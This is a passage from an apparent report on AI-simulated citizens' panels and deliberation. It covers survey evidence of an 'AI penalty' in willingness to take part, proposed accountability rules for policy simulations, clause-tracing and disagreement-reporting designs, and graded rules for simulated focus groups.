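In the German survey mentioned earlier, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*) tested whether people would accept AI in deliberation. The preregistered experiment included 1,850 adults, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six of the twelve tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they thought the deliberation would be.

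| Outcome | Effect of AI doing the task (95% range) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.30 points (−0.34 to −0.26) | −0.15 |
| Expected quality | −0.29 points (−0.32 to −0.26) | −0.22 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". It is statistically clear but fairly small. The penalty to willingness to take part grew by 0.13 points for each point on a scale of how risky people thought AI was. It shrank by 0.07 points for each point on how beneficial they thought it was, and by 0.10 for each point on how readily they attributed human qualities to it.

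They report little or no penalty among people with favourable attitudes to AI. But they estimate that belief in AI's benefits would have to be about three standard deviations stronger than average to remove the penalty on its own. They warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or income.

Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises, organises or combines arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising role. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones.

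People who have used systems such as the Habermas Machine or pluralistic agents tend to be more positive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that direct experience may explain the difference. But the public would not take part in a simulated panel, so people would have to judge it from a description, as the Germans did.

The experiment also described AI that helps human participants, so it cannot show how people would react to a panel with no humans on it. They might well like it less, since only 26 per cent of voters had a positive view of AI in a US poll that Luo and colleagues cite. Even high acceptance would not make the panel's results legitimate, because people in an earlier experiment reported more trust in the process when AI facilitators had steered the outcome.

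### Rules for simulations that inform policy

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations that inform consequential decisions:

- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral. Developers should calibrate them with data gathered together with those groups, check them against the groups' own accounts, and state what the model cannot capture.
- Do not simulate people without their participation. Those affected should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation afterwards.
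- Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, and the body that commissioned the simulation should not control its validation.

They also want developers to publish regularly updated reports on how they built and tested a simulation, how others have used it, and where it has failed.

Communities have to spend time on design and checking to meet these conditions, which brings back the attention limit. The New Zealand official could meet them only by doing most of the work before an outbreak. This might be worthwhile if one simulation informed many decisions. But people's accounts of their own lives can show only whether a model reflects their current experience, not whether it predicts what they would think after deliberating.

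### Clauses that people can trace and challenge

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. Software measures how similar the clause is to each contribution, then removes likely sources and regenerates the clause to see whether it changes. Participants can challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times a round. A random subset of them reviews the final statement before the whole group votes on it.

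In an invented example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them care most about disability access. A draft clause mentions inclusive design but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause, and the software offers three alternatives. This protects a minority against a careless summary, but not against a determined majority. Zaghouani suggests that 20 per cent of active participants should be able to force the group to reconsider a statement. That would be 40 people here, so the 12 could not do it alone.

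Zaghouani presents a design, without results, that assumes human contributors. In a simulated panel, a clause would trace back to an agent's sentence, then to a prompt and a model, but not to a person who could say the sentence was wrong. The final review would still be useful if real people did it. A random group of residents could read the simulated panel's report, challenge it and vote on it, but this would amount to a small human minipublic with briefing material written by AI.

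### Systems that report disagreement

Another safeguard is to avoid producing a single answer. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents with different demographic profiles and ethical frameworks debate a policy. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if no other agent answers it. If the agents don't agree, the system reports this as a result and assesses each position against several standards, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, gives two personas the same evidence and has one respond to the other. It then summarises the exchange and leaves judgment to the public.

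Reporting disagreement makes it harder for an official to claim that a simulation shows what the public thinks. But a simulated disagreement can be as inaccurate as a simulated consensus, and using two personas may make a many-sided dispute look two-sided. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot later recover a voice it leaves out at the start. They say that nobody should regard the outputs as consultations with the population, and that experts must interpret them.

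KITA AI can also rerun past policy debates with altered details to test whether its proposals change accordingly. This addresses a problem in the Shin-Kori test, where the models already had information about the real panel's recommendation.

### Rules for simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues offer the most specific rules, which are for political parties. Their first question is what a focus group is for. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue, they require a human group every time, because this understanding emerges from live interaction. If the party wants to compare options it already has, such as three campaign messages, the rules depend on how costly a mistake would be:

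| Stakes | Example | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist of messages | Language-model personas, with or without data on real voters |
| Limited and mostly reversible | Allocating campaign resources | Personas based on real data, or personas that researchers have checked with people |
| High | Paid advertising | Personas checked with people to decide what to test, then human groups or experiments before launch |

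However accurate the simulation is, they would ban parties from simulating a rival's voters to design attacks, using personas to refine messages that discourage targeted groups from voting, or optimising disinformation.

These rules would exclude most simulated citizens' panels. A minipublic is meant to find out what people conclude when they discuss an issue together, and Novelli and colleagues accept no substitute for people when the purpose is of this kind. The New Zealand official's plan could be acceptable if the simulation only suggests what to ask the community groups, but not if it replaces their answers.

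### Rehearsal, arguments, advice and decisions

Rehearsal is the easiest use of simulated participants to defend. If one behaves unrealistically while a facilitator is training, the facilitator may learn nothing or learn the wrong lesson, but an experienced colleague can correct that. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study in emergency preparedness, found that simulations can be useful if they are designed in specific ways, though not equally in every area of policy. Planners still need to check what they conclude from simulations before relying on it in a real emergency.

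Simulations can also help find arguments. An argument can be good even if no real person has made it, so the agents do not have to be representative. Organisers should collect people's own concerns first and say that the simulated arguments came from AI. They should also avoid reporting how many agents made each point, because readers could easily mistake the number for a measure of public support.

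Using a simulated panel to advise decision-makers is harder to justify. A civil servant who tells a minister that the panel preferred one option is presenting that preference as evidence of public opinion, which the results so far do not support. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), the campaign researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and repeat it back to them, so that people's sense of reality rests on something artificial. Later polls might then seem to confirm the simulation because it had helped to shape opinion.

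An emergency is the best candidate for an exception. Even then, the government should disclose the prompts and every run, give the measure an expiry date, and consult real people before renewing it. The government would also need evidence that similar simulations had predicted real deliberations well, and that evidence does not yet exist.

No simulation should make the decision. Rountree and Gastil argue for simulated panels but reject this use. Greater accuracy would not give the agents authority over anyone. Even President Moon's promise to follow the Shin-Kori panel is questionable under Lafont's argument, but its members were at least citizens who had heard both sides and would have to live with the result.
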